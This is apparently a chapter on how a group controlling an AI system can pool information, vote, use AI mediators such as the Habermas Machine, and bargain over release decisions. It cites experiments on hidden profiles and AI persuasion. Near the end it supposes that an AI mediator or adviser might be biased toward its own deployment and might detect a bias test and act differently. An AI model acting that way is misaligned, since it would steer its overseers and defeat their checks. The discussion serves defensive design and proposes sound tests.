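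Later studies have repeatedly found the same problem. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) summarises Lu, Yuan and McLeod's (2012) meta-analysis of 65 studies of hidden profiles. The quality of a group's decision had a correlation of 0.56, a large effect, with the share of the unshared facts that the group mentioned, but only 0.25 with the share of the discussion spent on such facts. A group can spend most of an hour on one unshared fact and never hear the others, so getting every fact mentioned matters more than discussing any one of them at length. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that, in the same meta-analysis, groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had full information.

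*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment that gave participants the same preferences and paid them for good decisions. Groups still chose the inferior option most of the time, so conflicting aims do not seem to be the main cause. Getting the facts mentioned is not enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt had people read the record of a discussion in which every fact came out, and readers who began with misleading information still hardly ever found the best option. People appear to give less weight to new facts that contradict what they already think.

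Members of a controlling group can circulate test reports and reread them during the meeting, which gives them a large advantage over the students, who had to hand back their descriptions and talk from memory. But some information may never be circulated. A government may not want to reveal what its intelligence service knows about a rival's model, and an engineer on the board may have a worry that is too vague to write down.

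### Groups that see the same evidence

Groups do much better when everyone has the same information. The economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, tested this with John Morgan because he suspected that committees were slow. For *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2000), they had Princeton students play two games, alone and in groups of five. In one game, a computerised urn began with equal numbers of red and blue balls and at some unknown point switched to 70% of one colour. Players drew balls until they were ready to guess which colour had become more common. They scored 60 points for a right answer and lost one point for each draw between the switch and their guess.

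Groups guessed correctly 89.3% of the time and individuals 84.3%. Average scores rose when the students moved from playing alone to playing in groups, and fell when they went back. Groups also needed no more draws than individuals before deciding. They probably spent more time, but Blinder and Morgan did not measure this because a central bank cares more about how many months of data it waits for. For a group controlling an AI system, the equivalent would be the number of evaluations the members demand before they act.

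In the other game, players set interest rates for a simulated economy to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%. Groups averaged 88.3 points out of 100 and individuals 85.3. Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the game with 252 students at Berkeley, and groups again scored higher, 86.6 to 81.1. Groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four. In some groups, the student with the best individual score served as leader, broke ties and earned double. These groups did no better than those without a leader.

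*Committees versus individuals*, a study that used a similar game at the London School of Economics, attributed part of the groups' advantage to majority voting and linked a significant further part to members sharing information and seeing how the others voted. The published version of Blinder and Morgan's first paper, also called *Are two heads better than one?*, reports that groups did not simply follow their average, median or best player.

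These games leave out much of what makes a release decision hard. All the players saw the same numbers, and each earned the group's score, with leaders earning double, so nobody had a reason to hide anything. The leaders were students who led strangers for an hour and could not dismiss anyone. Real committee chairs can have far more influence. Blinder and Morgan mention an estimate that the views of Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve in the 1970s, counted for about as much as those of everyone else on its interest-rate committee combined.

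### Whether discussion brings rankings into line

Discussion might also prevent majority cycles by making rankings single-peaked, which means that the options can be arranged on a line so that each member likes them less the further they are from that member's favourite. The best-known evidence is a 2013 study of deliberative polls by Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing papers, talks in small groups with a moderator and questions experts. The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted the same line, before and after the discussions. This share tended to rise, with larger increases on issues that had received little public attention and among people who had learned more.

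In the release dispute with a cycle, A's and B's rankings fit the line from release through restriction to withholding, but C's does not, so the share is two thirds. C ranks restriction last because it might give a few companies a dangerous advantage. If C learned during discussion that the vetted customers could include universities and small firms, C might rank restriction second again. The cycle would then disappear because the members would agree on what the question was about, even if they still disagreed about the best option.

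We should expect less of this in a controlling group for two reasons. In a sample of several hundred citizens, a few unusual rankings rarely matter, but in a group of three, one is enough to cause a cycle. Members of a controlling group have also usually thought about the issue for years, which makes it more like the well-known issues, on which deliberation changed less. Discussion can even create a cycle if it draws attention to a second question. C's worry about concentrated power could have had that effect if C first thought of it during a meeting.

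C's change of mind would also show that an apparent disagreement about values can rest on a belief about facts. Discussion can settle the factual part, but it may do little to resolve any disagreement that remains once the members accept the same facts. Few of the experiments separate the two kinds of disagreement, but most of the benefits they have found come from facts. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook fewer unshared facts if they believe their question has a demonstrably correct answer. This is another reason to ask "Could this model attack a power grid unaided?" before "Is it safe enough?"

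### Polarization and groupthink

Since the 1960s, many experiments have found that groups of like-minded people become more extreme after talking, an effect called group polarization. If most members lean towards caution or towards risk beforehand, the group leans further that way afterwards.

Becoming more confident after discussion need not be a mistake. Suppose three members all know the same four reassuring findings and four warnings, and each also knows one warning that the others don't. Each begins with five reasons to withhold the model and four to release it. After a full exchange, each has seven reasons to withhold and four to release, and is right to be more confident. Stasser and Titus describe a theory by Burnstein and Vinokur that groups polarize because members hear new arguments for the side they already favoured.

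Polarization is a mistake when members become more confident without learning anything new. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* notes that arguments members already share are more likely to be mentioned and repeated. If three people cite the same evaluation, it can feel like three evaluations. Members may also take a stronger position than they would alone because they want their colleagues to think well of them.

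Deliberative polls have not generally pushed people towards extremes, probably because participants start with mixed views and a moderator keeps both sides in the conversation. A consortium of states may also start with mixed views. The co-founders of a single company chose each other, often because they agreed about AI, so they are more like the groups that polarize.

The psychologist Irving Janis argued in 1972 that close-knit groups under pressure suppress their doubts to stay united. He called this groupthink and blamed it for the failed US invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The evidence for his theory is disputed. Janis chose cases that he already knew had ended badly, and laboratory experiments have not consistently found that close-knit groups decide worse. His claim that seeking agreement harms decisions has better support. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment by Postmes,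 Spears and Cihangir in which groups that valued critical thinking did better on a hidden profile task than groups that valued consensus. For a group that controls an AI system, a habit of agreeing is probably a greater risk than friendship among its members.

### Honesty under different voting rules

Members may also withhold facts deliberately, and the quota affects how much they gain by doing so. Suppose A accepts an accident risk of up to 10%, B up to 5% and C up to 2%. The shared evidence puts the risk at 1%, but A has a private test result that would raise the estimate to 4%. If release needs all three votes, A has a reason to hide the result, because C would block release after learning of it. If release needs only two votes, A loses nothing by disclosing the result, because A and B would still release the model at a risk of 4%.

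Majority rule does not always encourage honesty. If A's result raised the risk to 7%, B would object as well, and A would have a reason to hide the result under either rule. But unanimity discourages honesty more generally, because the most cautious member in effect decides and everyone else has a reason to make the model sound safe. Under majority rule, the median member decides. Members who do not know whether the median member is more or less cautious than they are cannot tell which way to exaggerate, so telling the truth may be their best choice.

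David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen proved in 2006 that, under a unanimity rule, members can be expected to disclose everything only if they all know that they would always want the same option given the same evidence. Whenever full disclosure is possible under unanimity, it is also possible under any other voting rule, but other rules sometimes allow it when unanimity does not. Their model assumes that nobody can check what a member says, so a group can remove much of the problem by having evaluators send their results directly to every member.

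People seem to be more honest than the theory predicts. Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv reported experiments in 2011 in which groups chose between two options by simple majority, a two-thirds majority or unanimity. The three rules produced clearly different results when participants could not talk. Letting them talk reduced those differences and improved decisions, and most people revealed their private information truthfully, even in groups whose members had conflicting interests.

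Blinder and Morgan found something similar in the urn game. Groups were right 89.2% of the time under majority rule and 89.5% under unanimity, because once three or four of the five agreed, the others almost always joined them at once. The majority may have persuaded them, or they may not have thought a few points were worth an argument. A founder who believes that a release could kill people would be harder to win over. When members talk, the choice of quota probably matters less than the theory suggests, but it is likely to matter most in the disputes they most want to win.

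### The AI system as an adviser

A controlling group can ask its AI system to take part in the discussion. The system could read every test report and point out facts that the members have overlooked, which might help with hidden profiles. But it could change their minds for bad reasons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that measured how persuasive AI systems can be.

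In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI system. Half the conversations lasted 14 minutes or less. The table shows the change in agreement relative to a conversation unrelated to politics.

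| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | Further change produced by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even after two more sessions practising against the AI, they remained about four points behind it. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

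The AI systems seem to have won by giving more information. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI to messages about as short and slow as a debater's, its advantage over the practised debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a partner had made inaccurate claims. Human persuaders who relied more on stories, values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts. The policy views that changed also involved values, but a large quantity of apparent facts was enough to change them.

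Five to ten months later, the change produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the change produced by humans was no longer detectable. This fading does little to help a group that votes on the same afternoon, particularly if it votes to publish a model's weights, which cannot be undone.

Hackenburg and colleagues studied private chats between strangers, and they warn that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. Members of a controlling group have usually known each other for years. The advantage was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The researchers had instructed the systems to persuade, which a controlling group presumably would not do. The more serious worry is that training has biased the AI adviser, especially when the group is deciding whether to release that same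 system.

If all the members share one adviser, whatever it tells them becomes shared information. In the earlier example of a group of seven, each of the adviser's claims would be about three times as likely to come up as a fact that only one member knows. Those claims could crowd out what members know individually, which is a reason for the group to meet. A false claim could also seem better supported than it is once several members have repeated it.

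Giving each member a private adviser causes different problems. Members could ask their advisers for arguments supporting what they already want and arrive with long lists of them. Advisers might also tell different members different things, which creates new hidden profiles. If the advisers all run on the same model, their errors will still tend to coincide, although seven separate conversations look like seven independent opinions. And a member with a better adviser might win arguments without having a better case. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even equal access would leave power with the companies that build the systems, because those companies can decide which positions a model will argue for.

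### Remedies

Nicholson and colleagues review experiments that tried to help groups with hidden profiles. Some of the remedies made members share more information without improving their decisions.

| Remedy | More information shared? | Better decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Include someone who really disagrees | yes | yes |
| Make the group rank every option | yes | yes |
| Tell members who knows about what | yes | yes |
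| Assign a member to argue for each option | yes | no |
| Make the group answer to outsiders | no | no |

The last row suggests that an outside auditor probably won't make a board share information better, although an auditor can still catch mistakes afterwards.

People often suggest that members write down their views before a discussion, but the value of doing so depends on what they write and who sees it. Stasser and Titus had every student privately record a preference and list the facts they remembered, and most of the groups with partial descriptions still chose badly. Sharing facts before preferences seems to help. In an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups found the best option when they exchanged facts first, compared with 7% when they began by stating their preferences. In a related experiment, 61% of people solved the problem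 when they did not know their colleagues' preferences and 28% when they did, even if one of those colleagues preferred the right answer. A controlling group could circulate each member's list of facts and keep members' risk estimates sealed until everyone had read the lists.

Assigned dissent has mixed results. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate, assigned to argue against the emerging choice, made better decisions than groups that talked freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out, and the benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger. Real disagreement appears to work better. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2006 that groups whose members disagreed before the discussion solved hidden profiles more often than groups whose members agreed. This was true even when nobody initially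 preferred the right option, and the disagreeing groups did better still when somebody did. Disagreement does not always help, however. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, a split between Y and Z did not make groups more likely to choose X. A company that wants real dissent about safety probably has to appoint directors who already disagree about it.

A gentler method is for the whole group to imagine that its decision has failed and list the reasons. Nicholson and colleagues tested a version of this in two studies of a hiring decision and found that it improved both information sharing and the quality of the decision. The method suits release decisions well because nobody has to play the opponent, but the evidence comes from hiring, where the stakes are far lower.

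The case for independent advisers rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. Suppose two advisers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated. They agree 68% of the time, and when they do, they are right 94% of the time. When they disagree, the group knows to investigate. If both run on the same model, their agreement may add no evidence, so the group should look for advisers from different developers and give at least one of them no stake in the release. It could also limit each adviser to a few short claims with sources that members can check. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, making the AI's messages shorter and slower reduced its persuasiveness only to the level of the best human persuaders.

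## Consensus reached through a mediator

Members can discuss a question thoroughly and still have no proposal that they would all accept. A mediator, who has no vote, can write one for them. Mediators often use a method called the single-text procedure:

1. The mediator asks each member separately what they want and why.
2. The mediator writes one draft for the whole group.
3. Each member criticises the draft but does not yet have to accept any of it.
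4. The mediator rewrites the draft, and the group repeats steps 3 and 4 until the changes stop helping.
5. Each member accepts or refuses the final text as a whole.

When each side brings its own draft, every change looks like a concession to an opponent. With a text that belongs to neither side, people find it easier to criticise the draft, and they commit only once, when they can see everything they would get in return.

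### Camp David, 1978

The best-known example is the September 1978 summit at Camp David, the US president's country retreat, where Jimmy Carter hosted Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin and Egyptian President Anwar al-Sadat. Israel and Egypt had fought repeated wars over the previous thirty years. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Two Weeks at Camp David*, Sadat believed that Gaza and the West Bank belonged to the Palestinians, while Begin insisted that God had given them to the Jews.

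Within a couple of days the two leaders were arguing so heatedly that they stopped speaking to each other. According to DocsTeach's *Jimmy Carter's Handwritten Notes About a "Framework for a Settlement..."*, Carter then became the go-between and worked out proposals with each leader in turn. *“Getting Control” at Camp David (June–September 1978)*, a set of online notes on the talks, reports that he insisted on keeping control of the "single negotiating text".

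Some of the drafts survive. In *40. Draft Text Prepared by the Assistant Secretary of State*, Harold Saunders of the US State Department wrote as if Begin and Sadat had already agreed, and left a blank for the day the talks would end. Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations* reproduces a draft by Carter on the Sinai peninsula, which Israel occupied. Carter wrote that Israeli forces would make an interim withdrawal between six and nine months after a peace treaty, then crossed out "six" and wrote "three".

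The Office of the Historian's *57. Editorial Note* describes "another tense moment" on the last day, 17 September, over the text of an American letter. Carter then walked to Begin's cabin with photographs of the summit signed for Begin's grandchildren, and Begin was moved. Begin and Sadat signed two framework agreements that day. Negotiators needed about six more months to turn one of them into the peace treaty of March 1979. Schaefer notes in *Push and Pull* that the treaty had held for nearly forty years.

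One success cannot show how much the procedure contributed. Carter led a superpower that both countries wanted on their side, so they had reasons to please him unrelated to his drafting. He also had unusually good information. The Center for Israel Education's *September 11, 1978* describes Sadat negotiating with the Americans without his own delegation, which kept defending harder positions.

A mediator who knows what each side would accept has a great deal of power over the result. In the earlier example, A, B and C wanted one, three and six months of testing, and all three would accept any period in that range over the twelve-month default. The mediator could therefore get unanimous agreement to one month, A's favourite, or to six, C's favourite. Unanimous acceptance shows that everyone prefers the text to the default, but not that it treats them equally.

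### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built an AI mediator that follows a similar procedure. They reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, October 2024). They named the mediator the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

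The machine consists of two versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. The larger one writes statements. The researchers trained it on texts that earlier participants had rated highly. The smaller one predicts how much a given person will agree with a statement, and they trained it on earlier participants' rankings. A small group, usually of five people, then uses the machine as follows:

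1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The larger model writes sixteen candidate statements for the group.
3. The smaller model predicts how each participant would rank all sixteen.
4. The machine combines these predicted rankings by the Schulze method and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several finalists.
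5. The participants rank the finalists themselves, and the Schulze method again picks a winner.
6. Each participant privately criticises the winner. The machine uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. Participants never speak to each other.

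### The Schulze method

The Schulze method picks the option that beats every other option in pairwise votes, if there is one. When majorities form a cycle, it compares how strong they are. For example, seven members could rank three drafts, which propose releasing a model, restricting it or withholding it, and use the method to choose one.

| Number of members | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
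| 3 | release | restrict | withhold |
| 2 | restrict | withhold | release |
| 2 | withhold | release | restrict |

Release beats restriction by five votes to two, restriction beats withholding by five to two, and withholding beats release by four to three. The method compares chains of victories that lead from one draft to another. A chain's strength is the number of winning votes in its narrowest victory. One draft defeats another if its strongest chain to that draft is stronger than the strongest chain back.

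| Drafts compared | Strongest chain forward | Strongest chain back |
|---|---|---|
| release and restrict | release beats restrict: 5 | restrict beats withhold, which beats release: 4 |
| release and withhold | release beats restrict, which beats withhold: 5 | withhold beats release: 4 |
| restrict and withhold | restrict beats withhold: 5 | withhold beats release, which beats restrict: 4 |

Release defeats both other options and wins. In effect, the method overrules the narrowest majority, the four members who would rather withhold the model than release it.

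Tessler and colleagues wanted a voting method whose result would not be changed by near-duplicates, because a language model that writes sixteen statements is likely to produce some. Suppose the machine adds a second restriction draft that every member ranks just below the first. Release still wins under the Schulze method. Under the Borda count, which gives points for each position in a ranking, release beats restriction 8 to 7 before the addition, but restriction wins 14 to 13 afterwards.

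### What the experiments found

The study had 5,734 participants in total, all adults living in the United Kingdom.

| Comparison | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's statement or a human mediator's | 439 in 75 groups | participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time |
| Revised statement or the original | 1,692 in 349 groups | participants preferred the revised one 64% to 68% of the time |
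| Agreement within groups before and after using the machine | the same 1,692 | rose by about 8 points |
| Agreement before and after reading each other's opinions, with no mediator | 372 in 75 groups | no significant change |

The machine had a real but modest advantage over human mediators. The human mediators were ordinary participants whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus, so the result is weak evidence about professionals. The machine also wrote longer statements, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but participants still endorsed its statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of what people had written. The machine's speed may matter more in practice, since it took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

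To measure agreement, the researchers subtracted the percentage of a group on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger side. A group of five split three to two scores 20, and one split four to one scores 60. An average rise of eight points is therefore equivalent to one person joining the larger side in one discussion out of five. In one of the three sets of groups, the share of discussions with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

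Human mediators seemed to have a similar effect. In the rounds where participants preferred the human's statement, their views converged about as much, which suggests that the procedure accounts for much of the effect. Tessler and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

The researchers also checked whether the machine's statements left out minority opinions. They placed each opinion and statement on a numerical scale from disagreement to agreement, then estimated how much the minority's opinions contributed to the group's statement. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the original statements and 36% in the revised ones, probably because minorities had more to criticise in the originals. Even so, opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

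The results held up in a "virtual citizens' assembly" of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. After three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison had risen from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit had not changed.

All the data are from 2023, and current language models are far more capable than Chinchilla, but a more capable model is not necessarily a better mediator. Tessler and colleagues found some evidence that their specially trained model did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had only been given instructions.

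### A later test with live discussion

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as facilitators in a live text chat. The models had a different role than in the earlier study, so this is not a replication, but it comes closer to a real meeting. Groups of three discussed how to divide a donation among three charities, and the final decisions of 879 people determined how the researchers split a real $7,200 donation. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the overall split.

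The main experiment had 675 participants. Each group held three five-minute discussions: one without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised what people had said, and one with an AI that asked questions when it detected problems such as premature agreement. Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. Agreement had little room to rise, because the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion.

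But the facilitators did affect where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators often repeated an unusual proposal from one person, which made it seem more important. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it needs confirmation.

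Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but counts of who spoke showed no improvement. A controlling group therefore cannot judge whether a mediator is neutral by how satisfied its members are or how often they agree.

### Whoever writes the drafts sets the agenda

Earlier sections described how a chair can control a result by choosing which options reach a vote. A mediator who writes the options has the same power. Suppose that A, B and C still want one, three and six months of testing, and that the mediator offers drafts of one month, six weeks and six months. A and B prefer six weeks to six months, and B and C prefer six weeks to one month, so six weeks wins. B's favourite, three months, would have beaten all of these, but the mediator didn't offer it. The mediator therefore halved the testing period, even though the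 members voted honestly and the votes were counted correctly.

The simplest defence is to let any member add a draft. B would add one proposing three months, and it would win. This works less well for long texts, because a missing compromise is harder to notice in them.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) points out that earlier methods can overlook bias in how a model generates statements. It proposes building fairness into the writing by using members' predicted preferences to choose each word or part of a word. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, applies its voting rule only after the statements are written.

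*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) also objects to the voting rule, arguing that the Schulze method is unsuitable for finding common ground because it lets a slight majority overrule everyone else. If a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins. This could happen in a particular group even though minorities were found to have a fair weight on average.

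They prefer a rule that gives each part of the group veto power in proportion to its size. A set of members can block a draft if they all prefer enough of the other drafts to it. A set that makes up 40% of the group must prefer more than 60% of all the drafts. Suppose five members have six drafts, and three members like an extreme draft best while two like it least. The Schulze method would select the extreme draft. Under the veto rule, the two members can block it because they both prefer the other five drafts, which are 83% of the total. Either of them could also block it alone, because a single member is 20% of the group and must prefer more than 80% of the drafts.

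A group can apply this rule by having its members take turns striking out their least favourite draft. With five members and six drafts, this leaves one draft that is nobody's least favourite. However, if the mediator writes six drafts that all favour A, the procedure only protects members from the worst of them.

Chooi and colleagues tested several rules on imaginary voters played by a language model. They measured roughly what share of voters a rule would have to ignore to avoid a veto. On abortion, the figure was 1.1% for the Schulze method and 0.1% for a rule designed around vetoes. The source of the statements could matter much more than the rule. When a language model that knew only the topic wrote the statement, the figure was 1.0% for a mixed population but 27.8% for a conservative one. A random statement by one of the conservative voters would have done better, at 17.5%. Real people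 might respond differently, but an AI mediator may well do worst with the members who are least like the people it learned from.

### Wrong predictions and exaggerated complaints

The Habermas Machine uses predicted rankings to discard most of its drafts before anyone sees them. Suppose the smaller model correctly predicts which of two drafts a person prefers 80% of the time, and its errors are independent. In a group of five, the predicted majority matches the real one 94% of the time if everyone prefers the same draft, 85% if the group splits four to one, and only 65% if it splits three to two. The predicted majority is therefore least reliable in close disputes, when the group most needs help.

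The participants' own votes correct some of these errors, but they cannot bring back a draft that the machine has already discarded. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and others discuss this limit of their system and warn that its predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or another language. They suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. A group of seven founders or nine governments would not need predictions, because each member could rank all sixteen drafts.

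Members can also mislead the AI mediator. C might want six months of testing but ask for twelve, hoping the mediator will choose a midpoint. When a group adopts the median of its members' requests, C gains nothing by exaggerating, but nobody has proved anything similar for a language model that works from written opinions. Minorities also gained influence between the original and revised statements, so a member who notices this could exaggerate their objections to a draft they already find acceptable.

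Tessler and others acknowledge that their system assumes people are sincere, and that some may learn to manipulate it through repeated use. Members of a controlling group would use it repeatedly, and they would have far more to gain from manipulating it than the study's participants did.

### Agreement on words alone

A draft can also win because it is vague. Suppose three members are choosing a policy for releasing models, and the mediator offers these drafts:

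- **Internal test:** The company may release a model if its own safety team puts the risk of a serious accident below 3%.
- **External test:** The company may release a model if an outside laboratory puts that risk below 0.5%.
- **General test:** The company may release a model once independent testing has shown that the risk is acceptable.

A likes the internal test best and the external test least, and C has the opposite ranking. B prefers the general test because both colleagues could accept it. The general test beats each of the other two by two votes to one, so the Schulze method selects it. All three members might also agree to it at the end of a single-text procedure.

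But A takes "independent" to mean independent of the team that built the model and considers 3% acceptable. C takes it to mean independent of the company and has 0.5% in mind.

| Test result | A's reading of the policy | C's reading of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team finds a 5% risk | withhold | withhold |
| Safety team finds a 2% risk | release | withhold |
| Outside laboratory finds a 2% risk | release | withhold |
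| Outside laboratory finds a 0.2% risk | release | release |

If the safety team reports a risk of 2%, whoever applies the policy decides whether to release the model. A chief executive who shares A's reading could release it and truthfully say that C voted for the policy. If each release needed C's consent, C could block this one and cite the same sentence in the policy.

A table like the one above reveals this problem, which doesn't show up in measures of endorsement because A and C both sincerely endorse the text. Before the final vote, the mediator could write a dozen imaginary test results and ask each member privately whether the draft would permit release in each case. The group would then know which cases it has settled and could decide what to do about the others.

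Some vagueness is worth accepting. At Camp David, Egypt and Israel agreed to negotiate a political process for the West Bank and Gaza. According to a later document published by the Office of the Historian, they had agreed on the basic text of their peace treaty and on withdrawal from the Sinai, but how to express the link between the treaty and that process was still one of three main unresolved issues. Insisting on a complete settlement might have prevented the treaty. Postponing a question is much riskier if someone can act on their own interpretation in the meantime, for example by publishing a model's weights.

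AI mediators can also follow instructions to be specific. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) tells its language model to write a single, clear position in great detail and to avoid listing several viewpoints. The system can be precise because it looks for several statements that each represent part of a population. A single statement for everyone tends to lose supporters as it becomes more precise. Tessler and others mention another option, a text that states that the group agrees on one point but disagrees on another. This would be more useful to a controlling group than a vague policy, because the members could vote or bargain over the remaining point.

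### Whether members need to argue with each other

Several critics object that the Habermas Machine replaces deliberation instead of improving it, because participants give their reasons to a computer rather than to each other. Many theorists of democracy hold that a group's decision is legitimate because of the reasoning that led to it. As the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes this tradition, participants should exchange reasons freely and be willing to change their minds.

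An article in Communications of the ACM adds that the study did not measure whether participants came to respect, trust or understand each other. The machine might only have found wording that hid their differences. Volpe (2025), as summarised in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), objects that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, so a system named after him that maximises agreement may conflict with his theory.

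Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can record several views, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. They concede that private mediation loses body language and the chance to build relationships. But it also removes the pressure to please others and prevents a confident speaker from dominating. In their later paper, they report that participants often said they had learned about other people's views and rarely felt pressure to adopt one.

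The experiments cannot settle the matter, because they did not compare the machine with a real discussion. Participants in the group without a mediator read and rated each other's opinions but could not answer them. Seven founders who jointly control a system and must work together for years after a decision lose more by not talking than strangers do. Private mediation can also leave a hidden profile unsolved. The mediator has only what members choose to write, and a text written for broad approval may leave out a warning that only one member knows about. The machine does not check facts, so if the members' opinions are misinformed, its statements may be too.

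Because of these problems, the members could share their facts and question each other before they ask the mediator to draft a policy.

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different concern in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argued that participants may have trusted the machine because they thought it was objective, without understanding the choices behind it, such as how it combines rankings. Outside judges did think the machine's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion than the human mediators' were. The machine's statements may have been more neutral, or may only have sounded so. Researchers could test how much the source matters by telling some participants that a person had written the machine's statement.

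### When members hold real power

The statements that participants endorsed in the Habermas Machine experiments had no practical consequences for them. Tessler and others say it is an open question whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. They see the machine's output as a proposal for people to accept or reject, but also suggest, more speculatively, that governments could use such a system to negotiate a text, perhaps only as a first stage.

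Confidentiality would matter much more. To find an acceptable text, a mediator has to learn what each member would accept if pressed. If C privately admits that four months of testing would be enough, and A finds out, A has no reason to offer five. A human mediator can keep that secret, but an AI mediator may store it in a log that the company running the system could read. That company may itself be a member of the group.

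A private interest does not always disqualify a mediator. At Camp David, Carter badly wanted an agreement, and Begin and Sadat knew it. They could take his interest into account, consult their own advisers and reject the text he proposed. The members of a controlling group may find a biased AI mediator harder to resist because they may not know which outcomes it favors.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) analyses a mathematical model in which an AI system rewrites the messages that people send each other. In the model, the direction of the system's bias affects where the group's opinions settle. The paper also cites earlier work showing that developers can control the opinions a language model expresses by training it further or altering its internal activity. If A's company built the mediator, A may therefore be able to bias its drafts slightly in A's favour.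 Even a slight bias could be enough to sway the group, since every draft the others see comes from the mediator.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents changed which conventions groups adopted, even though the agents had no special role as mediators. According to the paper, the resulting consensus may look from outside like one that people reached unaided.

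In their virtual assembly, Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the direction in which the machine's statements leaned and the direction in which people changed their minds. But they had not trained the machine to favour a side, so the result is only weak evidence about a machine whose owner has trained it to do so.

The conflict of interest is greatest when the mediator is the system whose release the group is debating. Its training may have made it tend to favour its own deployment, and the members might disagree about whether it does. They would then be relying on the system's neutrality to decide whether they could trust it.

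A group can test the mediator for bias by giving it mirror-image sets of opinions. One set could have four opinions for release and one against, and the other could have four against and one for. If the lone opponent gets a 10% weight in the first statement and the lone supporter gets 30% in the second, this suggests that the mediator favours release. The group would need many such pairs, because a single difference could be chance. A sufficiently capable system might also recognise the test and behave differently during it.

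Using several mediators would be safer than depending on one. The members could get two drafts from AI systems made by different developers and a third from a person, add their own, and vote on them all without knowing who wrote which. Any member could still refuse the result. But refusing protects a member only if they can tolerate what happens without an agreement, so a member who would suffer most from a deadlock may have to accept a text that everyone can see is slanted.

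## Bargaining and trading between members

Members who cannot agree on a single text may still be able to trade. If they care most about different issues, each can give way on those that matter less to them without changing their mind.

Suppose A and B disagree about who gets early access to a new model and how long to test it. A values getting their way at 8 points on access and 2 on testing, while B values it at 3 and 7.

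| Who decides access | Who decides testing | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 0 |
| A | B | 8 | 7 |
| B | A | 2 | 3 |
| B | B | 0 | 10 |

Tossing a coin for each issue would give A and B an average of 5 points each. If A decides access and B decides testing, A gets 8 points and B gets 7. The points measure how much each member cares about one issue relative to the other, so A isn't necessarily more satisfied than B.

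### Two ways to choose a deal

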